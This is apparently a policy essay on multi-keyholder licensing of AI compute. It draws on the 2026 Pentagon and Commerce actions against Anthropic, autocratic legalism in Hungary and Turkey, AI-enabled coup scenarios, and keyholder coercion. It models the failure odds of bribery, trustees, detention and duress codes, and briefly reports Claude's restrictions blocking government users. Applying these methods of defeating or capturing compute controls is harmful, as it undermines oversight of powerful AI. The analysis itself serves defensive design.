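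The 2018 act covers the risk that someone will "manipulate" a product so as to "deny" or disrupt its operation. Anthropic argued that Congress had hostile actors in mind. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, held that the law requires no bad motive, so Anthropic's reasons did not matter. According to CCIA, he read "manipulate" to include skillful control and "deny" to mean declining to allow something.

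The majority also viewed the facts differently. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the judges noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. There had also been a dispute over whether the contract barred its use in an ongoing overseas operation. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down and causing operations to fail. The majority also rejected the retaliation claim. In its view, the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term the department considered essential.

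Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented on the meaning of the statute, which she read as aimed at "nefarious actors" who use deception. She warned that the majority's reading makes a contractor a risk as soon as it is "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions" that the department finds unreasonable. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) also criticized the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to a different kind of threat.

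On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The request was still pending in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

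### The June shutdown

The second episode began on Friday, June 12, at 5:21 p.m., when Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. Anthropic said the government had ordered it to suspend all access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, "by any foreign national," including those living in the United States and those on its own staff. Because Anthropic had no reliable way to sort users by nationality, it withdrew both models from everyone within hours.

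The government did not publish the letter or its legal basis. Rozenshtein, who had filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, reconstructs the likely legal theory in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). Export-control rules cover information as well as goods, and treat releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. Commerce can also send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a license requirement immediately and without public rulemaking. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that Commerce had often used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but never nearly this broadly.

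Rozenshtein considers the theory plausible for a model's weights, the numbers that anyone with enough computing power could use to run a copy. The theory is weaker for ordinary use over the internet, because the weights stay on Anthropic's servers. Export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners' remote use of American software. In January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend them to remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought existing law was insufficient.

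The facts were also disputed. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that a trusted partner of both sides had shown how to bypass Fable's safeguards and get help with a working cyberweapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the method was narrow and exposed only minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict comparable models from other companies.

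Both sides signaled that they wanted a quick settlement. Anthropic was losing business, and a long ban could have damaged confidence in the whole American AI industry. The models returned on July 1, after 19 days, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). The article describes the result as a licensing system in practice and says OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. After the June letter, a company had good reason to take such a request seriously.

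In this case, the government forced a shutdown by ordering a company to withhold its technology. Users worldwide lost access, including Americans whom the order did not cover. Officials did not have to enter a data center, cut the power or obtain a key.

### How fast the pressure worked and how fast relief came

| Measure | Began | First relief | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bans on use by agencies and on business with military contractors | February 27 | Injunction after 27 days | Blocked permanently on August 27 |
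| Section 3252 designation | March 3 | Injunction after 23 days | Struck down on August 27 |
| Designation under the 2018 act | March 3 | None | Upheld on September 25; rehearing request pending |
| Export-control letter | June 12 | Access restored after 19 days | Lifted |

The first three measures did not change Anthropic's position, and its refusal still stood when the D.C. Circuit ruled, seven months after the ultimatum. The company also stayed in business, and in November it held the largest initial public offering on record, as the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*.

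That endurance is weaker evidence than it looks, because the court had suspended the broadest measures within a month. Lin made a similar point when the government cited Anthropic's revenue growth in the spring, after her injunction. Nobody knows how the company would have fared under a contractor ban that lasted all year. Even the narrower designation that survived can drive customers away. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers advised contractors to consider dropping Anthropic's products entirely.

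The June letter worked within hours because it required Anthropic to stop doing something, under a law with serious penalties. Blacklisting works more slowly. It reduces a company's income month by month and leaves the decision to the company, so it is a poor way to get a signature within days. It may be more effective before any dispute begins, when a firm is deciding whether to become a keyholder or how firmly to vote.

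### What carries over to keyholders

A keyholder would have a harder time in court than Anthropic on one important point, because keyholders can stop the chips by design. Anthropic's best evidence in San Francisco was that it could not switch off a deployed model. If "deny" means declining to allow, as the D.C. Circuit held, then a keyholder who refuses to renew a license for a cluster that the military uses is plainly denying its operation. Henderson's reading would protect a keyholder who refuses openly and in good faith, so the rehearing matters to any future scheme.

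However, the 2018 act applies to what the government buys, so it gives officials little leverage over a cluster that does no government work, unless its owner or another keyholder has federal contracts elsewhere.

The free speech defense also depends on how a keyholder refuses. Lin protected Anthropic's public criticism, and the D.C. Circuit treated refusing a contract term as separate from speech. A keyholder that silently declines to sign would therefore have the weakest retaliation claim. Publishing its reasons would strengthen the claim but also make it more likely to provoke the government.

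How much a blacklist hurts depends on what the keyholder has to lose. In the hypothetical Virginia cluster, the company that owns the chips is in much the same position as Anthropic. The auditing firm may be worse off, since a ban on dealing with military contractors could take away many of its clients, and it has no unique product to bring them back. The university institute sells little, though its university may depend on federal research money. A retired judge who held a key and had no business interests would have nothing to lose from a blacklist.

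The keyholders with the least to lose usually have the least money for lawyers. Anthropic filed suit in two courts ten days after the president's order. Its supporters in the D.C. Circuit included 149 former judges, retired senior officers and employees of rival AI companies. Even with those resources, it waited 17 days after filing for its first injunction. In a system with seven-day licenses, a keyholder would have to refuse two or three renewals in that time while its losses grew. Designers could reduce the problem by setting aside money for legal defense in advance and choosing keyholders whose income does not come from the government or its contractors.

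One determined keyholder may not be enough to stop a state from running the chips. The state will start with the keyholders who are easiest to pressure, so a 3-of-5 scheme fails once the third-easiest gives in.

Anthropic's refusal probably also lasted as long as it did because the government could manage without the company. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. The military kept using Claude for intelligence work in the war with Iran, according to Tech Policy Press, so the refusal did it little harm in the short term. A state that wants a locked cluster cannot get the missing signatures from a competitor. It may have other chips, but if the cluster holds a large share of the country's AI compute, the government would have much more reason to move from commercial pressure to a direct order. Seven months is therefore an optimistic estimate of how long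 keyholders could hold out.

The June letter is a closer precedent for forced shutdown. In the Virginia example, a letter telling the three American keyholders not to sign would halt the cluster within seven days, but a letter to the company that runs it would work faster. The keys would give the government new power mainly over clusters abroad that need American signatures.

The legal theory might fit such signatures better than it fits a chatbot. Rozenshtein notes that the export rules define technology to include information necessary for the "use" of controlled items. A license that a controlled chip needs to run comes close to that description, although no court has considered the question.

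Like Anthropic, keyholders may be unable to sort users. If they sign general licenses and are told to cut off foreign users, they can only stop the whole cluster. If they approve individual jobs and know who submitted each one, they can refuse the prohibited jobs and keep the rest running.

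## Power grabs that arrive as lawful orders

Anthropic won early relief in 2026 from a judge whom the government did not control. Most of a keyholder's legal defenses also depend on independent judges. Keyholders use these defenses to challenge an order's validity, so the defenses fail against a government that has already taken over the legislature and the courts. A keyholder who obeys every valid order will then sign whatever that government wants. No government is known to have used this method on an AI cluster, but Hungary and Turkey have used captured or weakened institutions against judges, officials and companies. Some of those companies were in much the same position as a corporate keyholder would be.

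### Taking over the sources of law

Autocratic legalism means using elections, statutes and courts to dismantle checks on power while keeping legal form. *Autocratic Legalism* (Scheppele, 2018) uses Hungary as its main example. Leaders who do this seldom have to break the law, because they can change it first. They tolerate a few opposition parties and newspapers. They target critics' jobs, benefits and business premises, which courts rarely treat as rights violations, and the country looks normal to a visitor.

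Amending the constitution is the strongest tool for leaders who have the votes. *Abusive Constitutionalism* (Landau 2013) found that the usual defenses, such as letting judges strike down unconstitutional amendments, are hard to use or easy to avoid. *Stealth Authoritarianism* (Varol 2015) looked mainly at lesser tools such as libel suits, selective prosecutions and surveillance laws. Governments present the surveillance laws as measures against terrorism or organized crime and then use them to discredit opponents. A keyholder would find this misuse hard to detect because a computing job labeled "counterterrorism" may really be for counterterrorism.

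The full sequence has four steps. A leader wins office, preferably with enough seats to amend the constitution. The government changes who the judges are or what the courts may review. It declares an emergency, or extends an old one, and gains the power to legislate by decree. It then issues orders that meet every formal requirement. A keyholder who examines only the order sees the last step and finds nothing wrong.

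Leaders can skip steps or change their order. Scheppele notes that the new autocrats do not start by declaring an emergency. Hungary's government spent almost ten years changing the law by ordinary votes before it gained a general power to rule by decree.

### Hungary from 2010 to 2026

In April 2010 Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, won 53 percent of the vote and 68 percent of the seats in Hungary's single-chamber parliament. Amending the constitution took only one two-thirds vote there, so Fidesz could change any law. That autumn it removed most of the Constitutional Court's power to review budget and tax laws. In 2011 it enlarged the court from 11 judges to 15. It also let individuals bring complaints to the court, which was likely to add many cases, and Scheppele recalls that critics could not tell whether the government was packing the court or helping it handle the work. Even with its two-thirds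 majority, Fidesz took three years to capture the court.

The government took control of the lower courts faster. Parliament cut the judges' retirement age from 70 to 62, which opened up nearly half of the lower-court presidencies because the most senior judges usually held them. The EU's Court of Justice ruled the cut unlawful in November 2012, ten months after it took effect, but most of the displaced judges never got their old posts back. In 2013 the government lifted an age limit so that five of its preferred Constitutional Court judges could stay, according to Human Rights Watch's *Hungary* (2026).

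Hungary's government declared a "state of danger" over the pandemic on March 11, 2020. On March 30, parliament voted 137 to 53 to let the government suspend or override statutes by decree for as long as the emergency lasted. The act had no end date, though opposition parties had offered to support it if one was added.

This emergency ended in June, but the government declared another in November and a third in May 2022, over the war in Ukraine. EconoTimes' *Hungary Ends Emergency Rule as EU Flags Unfinished Reforms* (2026) reports that Orbán's successor let the third expire on May 13, 2026. The new government has extended a separate migration emergency, introduced in 2016, to December 31, although Human Rights Watch's *Hungary Extends Abusive Migration State of Emergency* (2026) finds that the conditions for it no longer exist.

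The decrees also affected private companies. In spring 2020 the government sent military teams to about 140 firms it considered essential. In April it put a packaging company, Kartonpack, under state supervision and installed new managers.

### Turkey after July 2016

On July 15, 2016, part of the Turkish army tried to overthrow President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, and about 250 people died resisting. The government blamed the followers of Fethullah Gülen, a cleric living in the United States. It declared a three-month state of emergency on July 20 and extended it seven times, until July 2018.

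The process that took years in Hungary took only days in Turkey. The day after the coup attempt, the council that supervises judges suspended 2,745 judges and prosecutors, and police detained two of the Constitutional Court's 17 members. The first emergency decree, on July 23, closed more than 1,000 private schools and 15 universities. About 125,000 public employees eventually lost their jobs by decree, many of them because their names appeared on an attached list. In October the Constitutional Court ruled that it had no power to review emergency decrees. The constitution's wording supported that ruling, although the court had reviewed some emergency decrees in the early 1990s.

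State trustees took over companies with alleged links to Gülen. A court had already put trustees in charge of Koza İpek, a mining and media group, in October 2015, before the emergency. A decree in September 2016 gave the job to a state agency, the Savings Deposit Insurance Fund. By mid-2017 the fund controlled about 965 companies with some 46,000 employees and assets of 41 billion lira, then worth about $11 billion.

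If a company holds a key, a government could get its signature by putting the company under a trustee, who would have legal authority to use the key and would do so willingly. Suppose a 3-of-5 scheme gives keys to a chief justice, a national auditor, a cloud company and two foreign universities. The government could appoint the first two officials and put a trustee over the company. It would then have three signatures without threatening anyone, and the signature log would look normal.

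Designers could have the system suspend a key whenever its holder changes owners or managers, until the other keyholders approve the new ones. This stops the trustee from signing, but it also lets a state disable keys by taking over the companies that hold them. In this example, losing three keys would stop the cluster.

Turkish voters approved a stronger presidency by 51 to 49 percent in April 2017, during the state of emergency. The new presidency included a lasting power to issue wide-ranging decrees, so Erdoğan needed the emergency less by the time it ended.

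### Emergency powers in the United States

An American president can declare a national emergency alone, but cannot rewrite the constitution that way. In 2018 the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute, counted 136 statutory emergency powers, 123 of which the president can use after declaring a national emergency. Its later counts are closer to 150. Few of these powers have an obvious connection to AI compute.

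Ending an emergency is much harder than declaring one. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, Congress could originally end one without the president's consent, but a Supreme Court decision in 1983 made that procedure unconstitutional. Congress now needs the president's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses. In 2019 it voted twice to end the emergency that President Trump had declared to pay for a border wall, and he vetoed both resolutions. It did end the COVID-19 emergency in April 2023, a month before President Biden had planned to. The emergency that President Carter declared over the Iranian hostage crisis in November 1979 was still in force more than 45 years later.

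Judges sometimes block a particular use of emergency powers, but they rarely question whether the emergency exists. Even these limited rulings may not last. In December 2019 a federal judge in Texas blocked some of the money for the border wall, and an appeals court suspended his order within a month.

Huq and Ginsburg (2018) considered a sudden collapse of American democracy much less likely than slow decay. They thought the constitutional safeguards against decay were weak, and that the outcome would depend more on political leaders and popular resistance than on institutions. Keyholders would be another institution, and whether they held out would also depend partly on those leaders and on popular resistance.

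### How a head of state could use AI compute

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, considers what such a leader could do with AI that surpasses top human experts in political strategy, cyber offense and weapons design. In one scenario, a head of state cites national security to put all frontier AI development under a new agency and gains exclusive access to its best systems. His party uses them to win landslide elections. He spies on the population and takes selected opponents to court. He then stages a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, blames a foreign country, invokes emergency powers and eventually dissolves the legislature.

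Keyholders would struggle to know when to refuse. Centralizing AI development may be lawful, campaign messages are lawful, and the prosecutions might rest on existing statutes. The staged attack is plainly criminal, but the keyholders might see only a request to search for software flaws. Forethought notes that defensive and offensive work can look very similar at that stage.

AI would also make existing laws more dangerous. Governments often lack the staff to use their powers fully, and AI workers could carry out mass surveillance or selective enforcement at low cost. These workers could also replace the officials who now refuse improper orders or leak them to the press. In 2016 the Turkish government needed thousands of police officers, prosecutors and clerks to carry out its purge. A leader with a loyal AI workforce might need hardly anyone, but if that workforce ran on governed compute,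 he would still need the keyholders' cooperation.

Forethought recommends that orders to large groups of autonomous weapons require approval from several senior officials, perhaps with a judicial veto. It admits that a powerful leader could remove many such safeguards, but it expects many potential usurpers to be opportunists who would act only if an easy opening arose. If so, keyholders could prevent some power grabs even if a determined government would eventually defeat them.

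### Obeying any order a court approves

A keyholder might agree to sign whenever a court has approved the order. This rule is clear, doesn't require private citizens to judge their own government, and works while the courts are independent. In Colombia, President Álvaro Uribe had the constitution amended in 2004 so that he could run for a second consecutive term. When his supporters sought a third, the Constitutional Court blocked it (Dixon and Landau, 2022, *Healing Liberal Democracies*). A Colombian keyholder who followed the court would have refused to help Uribe prolong his rule, with the backing of the country's highest constitutional authority.

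In Cambodia, the same rule would have led a keyholder to help destroy the opposition. The ruling party asked the Supreme Court to ban its only significant rival, and the court did so in November 2017. High courts in Bolivia, Honduras, Nicaragua and El Salvador have removed presidential term limits for incumbents. Landau and Dixon (2020) found in *Abusive Judicial Review* that such decisions are not uncommon. The trustees at Koza İpek also had a court order.

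The keyholders could obey only independent courts, but they would then have to decide when a court has stopped being independent. They could agree in advance on warning signs, such as the enlargement of the highest court or the early removal of its judges, but governments restoring democracy sometimes do these things too. In Ecuador, a temporary council created by a 2018 referendum removed all nine Constitutional Court judges, saying that former president Rafael Correa had chosen them to serve his interests. Correa's supporters called the removal a coup, but Dixon and Landau think the council was right about the judges.

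### Refusing listed uses whatever the law permits

Keyholders could instead publish a short list of uses they will never approve, so that even a government that has captured the courts can't get approval for them. Such a list would have helped during Turkey's purge, when the authorities treated use of a messaging app called ByLock as evidence of membership in Gülen's network and identified tens of thousands of suspects that way. In December 2017 prosecutors admitted that 11,480 people had been wrongly linked to the app. A keyholder whose list ruled out searching communications data for political suspects would have refused to run that analysis, even though the courts accepted the evidence.

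The same approach could have gone wrong in Turkey on the night of July 15. A keyholder might well have listed military operations inside the country among those it would refuse to support, which would have denied the elected government help while its own soldiers were bombing parliament. Forethought tentatively suggests a similar rule for autonomous weapons, under which human soldiers would have to handle any domestic insurrection.

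A list also misses harmful uses that look harmless. Forethought notes that some steps toward a coup are legal and others resemble ordinary lobbying. Drafting a retirement law for judges is routine legal work that no plausible list would include, yet such a law gave Orbán control of much of the Hungarian judiciary. Keyholders can apply a list only if they approve individual jobs instead of general licenses.

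### Requiring several branches or the opposition to agree

Approval by several branches of government helps only if the branches are independent. In March 2020 Fidesz or its appointees controlled Hungary's parliament, presidency and Constitutional Court, so their joint approval would have provided little protection. eucrim's *Hungary* (2026) cites a similar criticism of more recent rules that require parliament to authorize emergency decrees overriding its acts. The Hungarian Helsinki Committee, a human rights group, pointed out that this requirement does not restrain a government with a stable two-thirds majority.

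Requiring the opposition's approval would have worked better. The opposition voted against open-ended rule by decree but was willing to accept a version with an end date. Keyholders who waited for its consent could have supported emergency work for a limited period and then asked for its consent again.

Someone still has to decide who counts as the opposition. Turkey's parliament approved the 2016 emergency by 346 votes to 115, with support from one opposition party, the nationalist MHP. Cambodia soon had no significant opposition party left to consult.

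This rule can also block a government that voters elected to undo the damage. In April 2026 Péter Magyar's Tisza party won 54 percent of the vote and 70 percent of the seats. Sadurski (2026), in *Special Feature*, notes that the result almost exactly mirrored Orbán's victory in 2022. Orbán's party, Fidesz, is now the main opposition, with 26 percent of the seats. If keyholders needed Fidesz's consent, it could stop the new government from using governed compute even to investigate corruption under the previous government.

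Magyar's methods make the keyholders' task harder still. In June, parliament retroactively limited prime ministers to eight years in office, which in practice bars Orbán from returning as prime minister, according to OSW's *Nowelizacja Konstytucji Węgier* (2026). In July, it passed an amendment ending the term of President Tamás Sulyok, whom the Fidesz majority had elected in 2024. Sulyok signed it on the last of the five days he was allowed and complained that the government had trampled on the rule of law (Spike, *Hungary's president signs a constitutional amendment ending his term*, 2026).

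The amendment plan also included a new retirement age that would remove the head of the Constitutional Court. Human Rights Watch compared this to Fidesz's treatment of judges in 2011. *Magyar's Rule of Law Chainsaw Risks Cutting Down the Roots* (Jaraczewski, 2026) calls the two dismissals dangerous but necessary, and *How Is Hungary's New Government Doing?* (Carothers, 2026) rates the new government well overall. If informed observers disagree this much about an open parliamentary debate, keyholders will often disagree about a classified request.

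Sulyok's removal also shows the risk of giving keys to public offices. If his office had held one, parliament could have transferred it to a president of its choosing, and Sulyok would have signed the transfer himself. Keys that belong to named people are less likely to be captured this way, particularly if the other keyholders choose their successors, but a group that chooses its own members answers to nobody outside it.

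### The charge of usurpation

Critics can fairly object that keyholders who defy a lawful order are seizing power themselves. Under a 4-of-5 rule, two unelected people whom voters could not remove could stop a government from using its country's most powerful computers. They might misunderstand a threat because the evidence is secret, or they might dislike the party in office. Thayer made much the same complaint about Anthropic, which has a stronger claim to refuse because it is a company selling its own product.

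The best reply draws on Scheppele's argument that a constitution may frustrate today's majority to ensure that future majorities can still choose and remove their leaders. On that principle, keyholders could refuse to help a government spy on opposition candidates or cancel an election. It would not justify blocking an unwise weapons program, so it supports only a very short list of refusals.

Defenders might add that keyholders can only refuse to sign. They cannot command the police or pass laws, and a refusal leaves the state with all its other powers. This argument is less convincing if hospitals or air defenses depend on the cluster, because the keyholders could then demand a great deal in return for their signatures.

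Democracies already rely on some unelected guardians. Katz (2022) distinguishes judicial safeguards from "bureaucratic" ones such as election monitors, ombudsmen and inspectors general. These officials have a better claim to authority than private keyholders because a law created their posts, but governments can also remove them. In January 2025, President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general in one night. A keyholder scheme created by statute would likewise have democratic approval but be easy for a captured legislature to abolish. A private scheme would be harder to abolish but also harder to justify.

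The best time to seek approval for the list of forbidden uses is before anyone knows who will benefit. Forethought argues that even powerful leaders have reason to support safeguards against coups while they are unsure who will be in a position to seize power. A legislature could therefore adopt the list with votes from all major parties. A later majority could repeal it, but would have to do so in public.

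Keyholders could also limit their own power by agreeing that a refusal lapses after 60 days unless they renew it by a larger majority. They might also publish their reasons and accept the legal penalties. These steps would answer much of the objection that keyholders are usurping power, but a government in firm control of its courts might wait for the refusal to lapse. Turkey's emergency lasted two years, and Hungary's most recent state of danger lasted almost four.

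## Coercing keyholders in person

A government unwilling to rely on courts and blacklists can detain keyholders, threaten their families, blackmail them or bribe them. It still needs m signatures to run the chips, but it can shut them down without any keyholder's cooperation by detaining enough of them that fewer than m remain free to sign.

### The odds when each keyholder decides alone

Suppose the state presses all n keyholders, and each yields with the same probability p, whatever the others do. The chance that at least m yield is the sum, over k from m to n, of

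C(n,k) p^k (1 − p)^(n−k)

Here C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k people from n, and each term is the chance that exactly k people yield. For a 3-of-5 rule with p = 0.3, the terms for three, four and five people are 0.132, 0.028 and 0.002, which add up to about 0.16.

| Chance that each keyholder yields | 3-of-5 fails | 4-of-5 fails | 5-of-9 fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | under 0.01 | under 0.01 |
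| 0.3 | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.90 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.92 | over 0.99 |

Requiring four of five signatures instead of three helps a lot when each keyholder's chance of giving in to coercion is in the middle of the range. Moving from 3-of-5 to 5-of-9 helps only if that chance is below 0.5, and makes coercion easier if it is above 0.5. The 4-of-5 rule also makes it easier for a state to force a shutdown, because two keyholders can block approval by refusing to sign. If each has a 0.3 chance of giving in, the chance that at least two do is 0.47.

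Nobody has measured p, the probability that a keyholder yields, for people in this position, and it would rise over time because a state can keep trying. If each keyholder has a 30 percent chance of yielding in any given week, a 3-of-5 rule fails with probability 0.16 after one week, 0.52 after two and 0.78 after three.

### When one surrender leads to others

These figures hold only if the keyholders' decisions are independent, which is unlikely if one police force can arrest all five on the same morning. Their treatment then depends on how far the same government will go. Suppose that government is equally likely to be ruthless (p = 0.9) or restrained (p = 0.1). The average p is still 0.5, but a 4-of-5 rule now fails with probability 0.46 instead of 0.19. Spreading keyholders among several countries would make their decisions more independent.

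Keyholders also react to each other. Once one has signed, the rest may feel they are suffering for nothing. In the two-week example, the 3-of-5 rule fails with probability 0.71 instead of 0.52 if each holdout's chance of yielding in the second week rises to 50 percent once anybody has given in. Interrogators can get the same effect by lying about who has signed. Keyholders could catch the lie by checking a shared signature log, but not while they are locked in a cell.

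Bribery can exploit the same weakness. Economists who study vote buying have described an offer that the state could adapt. Under a 3-of-5 rule, it would promise each of the five keyholders a small payment for signing, plus a fortune if that signature turns out to be decisive. A keyholder who expects the other four to sign can't stop anything by refusing, so may as well take the small payment. If all five reason this way, no signature is decisive and the state never pays the fortune. This works only if the state can reach more than m keyholders. If it can reach only three, each signature is decisive and it has to pay all three in full.

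Bribery and blackmail are also harder to notice than arrests, since the keyholder goes on living normally and may help to hide the arrangement.

### Kidnappings of cryptocurrency holders

Criminals already use violence to get cryptographic keys, because anyone with the key to a cryptocurrency wallet can move the money immediately and irreversibly. *Une famille ligotée chez elle pour un code crypto* (Loupia, 2026) describes how five men held a couple and their three children at home near Le Mans for 40 minutes in January to get an access code.

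The security firm CertiK confirmed 72 physical attacks on cryptocurrency holders in 2025, 75 percent more than the year before. According to Insurance Journal's *Crypto Crime Escalates With Kidnappings, Cons and Human Coercion* (2026), the true number is probably higher because victims often settle privately. The Record's *'Wrench' attacks against crypto holders appear to be on the rise* reports that CertiK found another 52 in the first half of 2026, up from 39 a year earlier.

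According to Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency payments, 67 percent of the attackers' attempts ended in a payment in 2024, 49 percent in 2025 and 26 percent in the first half of 2026 (The Block, *More than $30 million stolen in violent crypto attacks in 2026*, 2026). If these were values of p, a 3-of-5 rule would fail with probability 0.80, 0.48 and 0.11.

The 2024 figure is probably the closest to what a state could achieve. Chainalysis attributes the later decline to a wave of indiscriminate attacks in France that displaced better-planned ones, and a security service would plan well. It would also have months to coerce a keyholder, rather than a home invader's hours. But people may give up their savings more readily than they would help a dictator. The figures also measure willpower poorly, because some attempts fail when the police arrive or somebody blocks the transfer.

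Attackers targeted a holder's relatives or acquaintances to reach the holder in 25 to 30 percent of cases by early 2026, up from almost none in 2021.

Some cryptocurrency owners protect their wallets by requiring several keys to approve a transfer. Gadget Review's *The Shift Toward Physical Violence Targeting Global Crypto Markets* asserts that this is useless once attackers threaten a victim's family, but there is no well-documented case in which shared keys decided the outcome. The closest case is the January 2025 kidnapping of David Balland, a cofounder of the wallet maker Ledger. The kidnappers cut off one of his fingers and demanded the ransom from another cofounder, so it did not matter whether Balland himself could pay. A state could likewise hurt one keyholder to get signatures from the others.

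### The people who guard the internet's root key

The root key of the domain name system (DNS) is one of the best-documented examples of several named people guarding one key. DNS is the directory that turns website names into network addresses, and the root key lets software detect forged entries. ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates the system, keeps the key in secure hardware in El Segundo, California, and Culpeper, Virginia. About four times a year, staff and outside volunteers meet at one of the sites for a signing ceremony, which requires three of that site's seven volunteer "crypto officers." Seven other volunteers hold smartcards for restoring the key from backup, and at least five of them must take part to restore it.

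IANA, the part of ICANN responsible for the key, uses the same binomial formula. Activating the hardware normally takes at least seven trusted people in four roles. IANA's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2025) puts the chance that enough of them would collude at less than one in a million, assuming that 5 percent of trusted people are dishonest. But if there are two people for each of the four staff positions and coercion raises that share to 50 percent, the chance is about one in four.

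The volunteers also have less power than the 3-of-7 rule suggests. A crypto officer carries the key to a safe deposit box inside the facility, and the smartcard that activates the hardware stays in that box. Under IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2022), staff force the box open if the officer's key is unavailable.

Davies (2020), in *Root KSK Management in 2020*, recalls that ICANN staff had previously drilled out the boxes of two volunteers who resigned. In February 2020 the lock on a safe failed, and a locksmith needed about 20 hours to get through it. When the pandemic stopped travel that April, four volunteers sent their credentials to ICANN staff, who held the ceremony while the volunteers watched remotely. The staff also signed nine months of material instead of the usual three. Myasoedov (2020) had warned that using the credentials without their holders present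 would "shatter confidence" in the model.

The volunteers agreed to the change in 2020, but a state that occupied either building could force open the boxes without their consent. ICANN can tolerate this risk because, as Davies explains, the design mainly guards against undetected access. If IANA discovers a theft, it can publish an interim replacement key within 48 hours. But replacing the keys to an AI cluster would not undo a training run that a state had already finished.

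Keyholders for AI compute would therefore need to keep their keys well away from the data center. The US government considered a closer model in 2008, set out in *Proposed Process Flow No. 6*, in which separate organizations would each have held a fragment of the root key itself.

### Keyholders in exile

A keyholder who flees abroad depends on the new country for safety. *Collaboration and Resistance* (Gorokhovskaia and Vaughan, 2026) records 126 physical incidents in 2025 in which governments pursued critics abroad, bringing the total since 2014 to 1,375. At least 54 governments have tried to silence exiles this way. Freedom House, which maintains the database, found that ten governments committed nearly 80 percent of the incidents through 2024.

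Of the incidents in 2025, 49 were detentions and 48 were unlawful deportations, so exiles often have reason to fear the police of the country they live in. At least 11 cases involved notices circulated through Interpol, the international police organization. Kenya has admitted helping Ugandan agents seize the opposition politician Kizza Besigye in Nairobi in November 2024. Two months later, armed men in the same city abducted Maria Sarungi Tsehai, a critic of Tanzania's president, and tried to get into her phone. They released her soon afterward. If she had been a keyholder, they might have needed only a few minutes with her signing device to sign with her key.

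These counts can't supply a value for p, because nobody knows how many exiles governments wanted to reach but could not. They also cover only direct physical incidents, so a threat to an exile's parents at home would not appear. A keyholder whose signature could start a country's largest cluster would be worth far more effort to a government than most dissidents are.

### Secret identities and duress signals

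A scheme might keep the keyholders' names secret so that a state can't find and threaten them, but secrecy works better against criminals than against governments. Chainalysis thinks many of the French attackers found their victims through data that a tax official allegedly stole and sold, including names, addresses and holdings. A government already has its own tax records, and it can also watch the data center's network traffic to see where each week's licenses come from.

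Secrecy also has drawbacks. If a secret keyholder disappears, no journalist will ask why, and the public cannot check whether the keyholders are independent. IANA instead publishes its volunteers' names and countries in *Trusted Community Representatives*.

A duress signal lets captives warn others while appearing to cooperate. A keyholder might have a second passcode that produces an invalid signature, but then the chips stay locked and the interrogators soon realize they were deceived. If the passcode instead produces a valid signature with a hidden warning, the chips start, and the warning helps only if somebody can still shut them down.

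Designers could add a 72-hour wait between signing and activation, during which the other keyholders could cancel. But the state can also read the design, so it will know that duress codes exist and can threaten worse treatment if the chips don't start. This endangers even captives who used the real code, because they cannot prove it. A bribed keyholder would not send a duress warning.

### Keys that expire or can be destroyed

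A captured key is useful only until it expires. If the keyholders have shares of one private key, they can replace the shares without changing anything on the chips. In the standard method, the private key is the value of a secret polynomial at zero, and each share is the polynomial's value at some other point. The polynomial has degree m − 1, so it takes m shares to work it out. To refresh the shares, the keyholders add a random polynomial of the same degree whose value at zero is zero. This changes every share but not the private key, and old shares no longer work with new ones.

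With a monthly refresh under a 3-of-5 rule, the state has to capture three shares in the same month. If it detains one keyholder, the other four can refresh without her and make her share useless. That leaves a 3-of-4 rule, so two keyholders, rather than three, are enough to block use of the key. The method fails completely if three people keep their old shares, secretly or under orders, or if the state extracts three current ones, because any three shares from the same month reveal the private key. Later refreshes cannot make the key secret again.

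Each destroyed key makes forced activation harder. If the state has an independent probability p = 0.5 of coercing each keyholder into signing, it defeats a 3-of-5 rule with probability 0.50. That probability falls to 0.31 after one keyholder destroys a key, and to 0.13 after a second does, because all three remaining keyholders must then sign. After a third key is destroyed, the state cannot force activation through the keyholders.

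This protection puts the owners' own access at risk, since losing two keys leaves no margin for accidents and losing a third may stop the cluster for good. ICANN can recover from losing the root key because operators worldwide can update their software to trust a new one, and it normally has at least 33 days of signatures ready to use. Chips with public keys wired into the silicon can't be updated to trust a new key. A state that wants to deny others the use of a cluster could also force keyholders to destroy their keys, which would make the shutdown permanent.

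Keyholders who destroy a key may face prosecution. They may also still face violence, since interrogators can always suspect that there is a backup.

### Institutions and rotation

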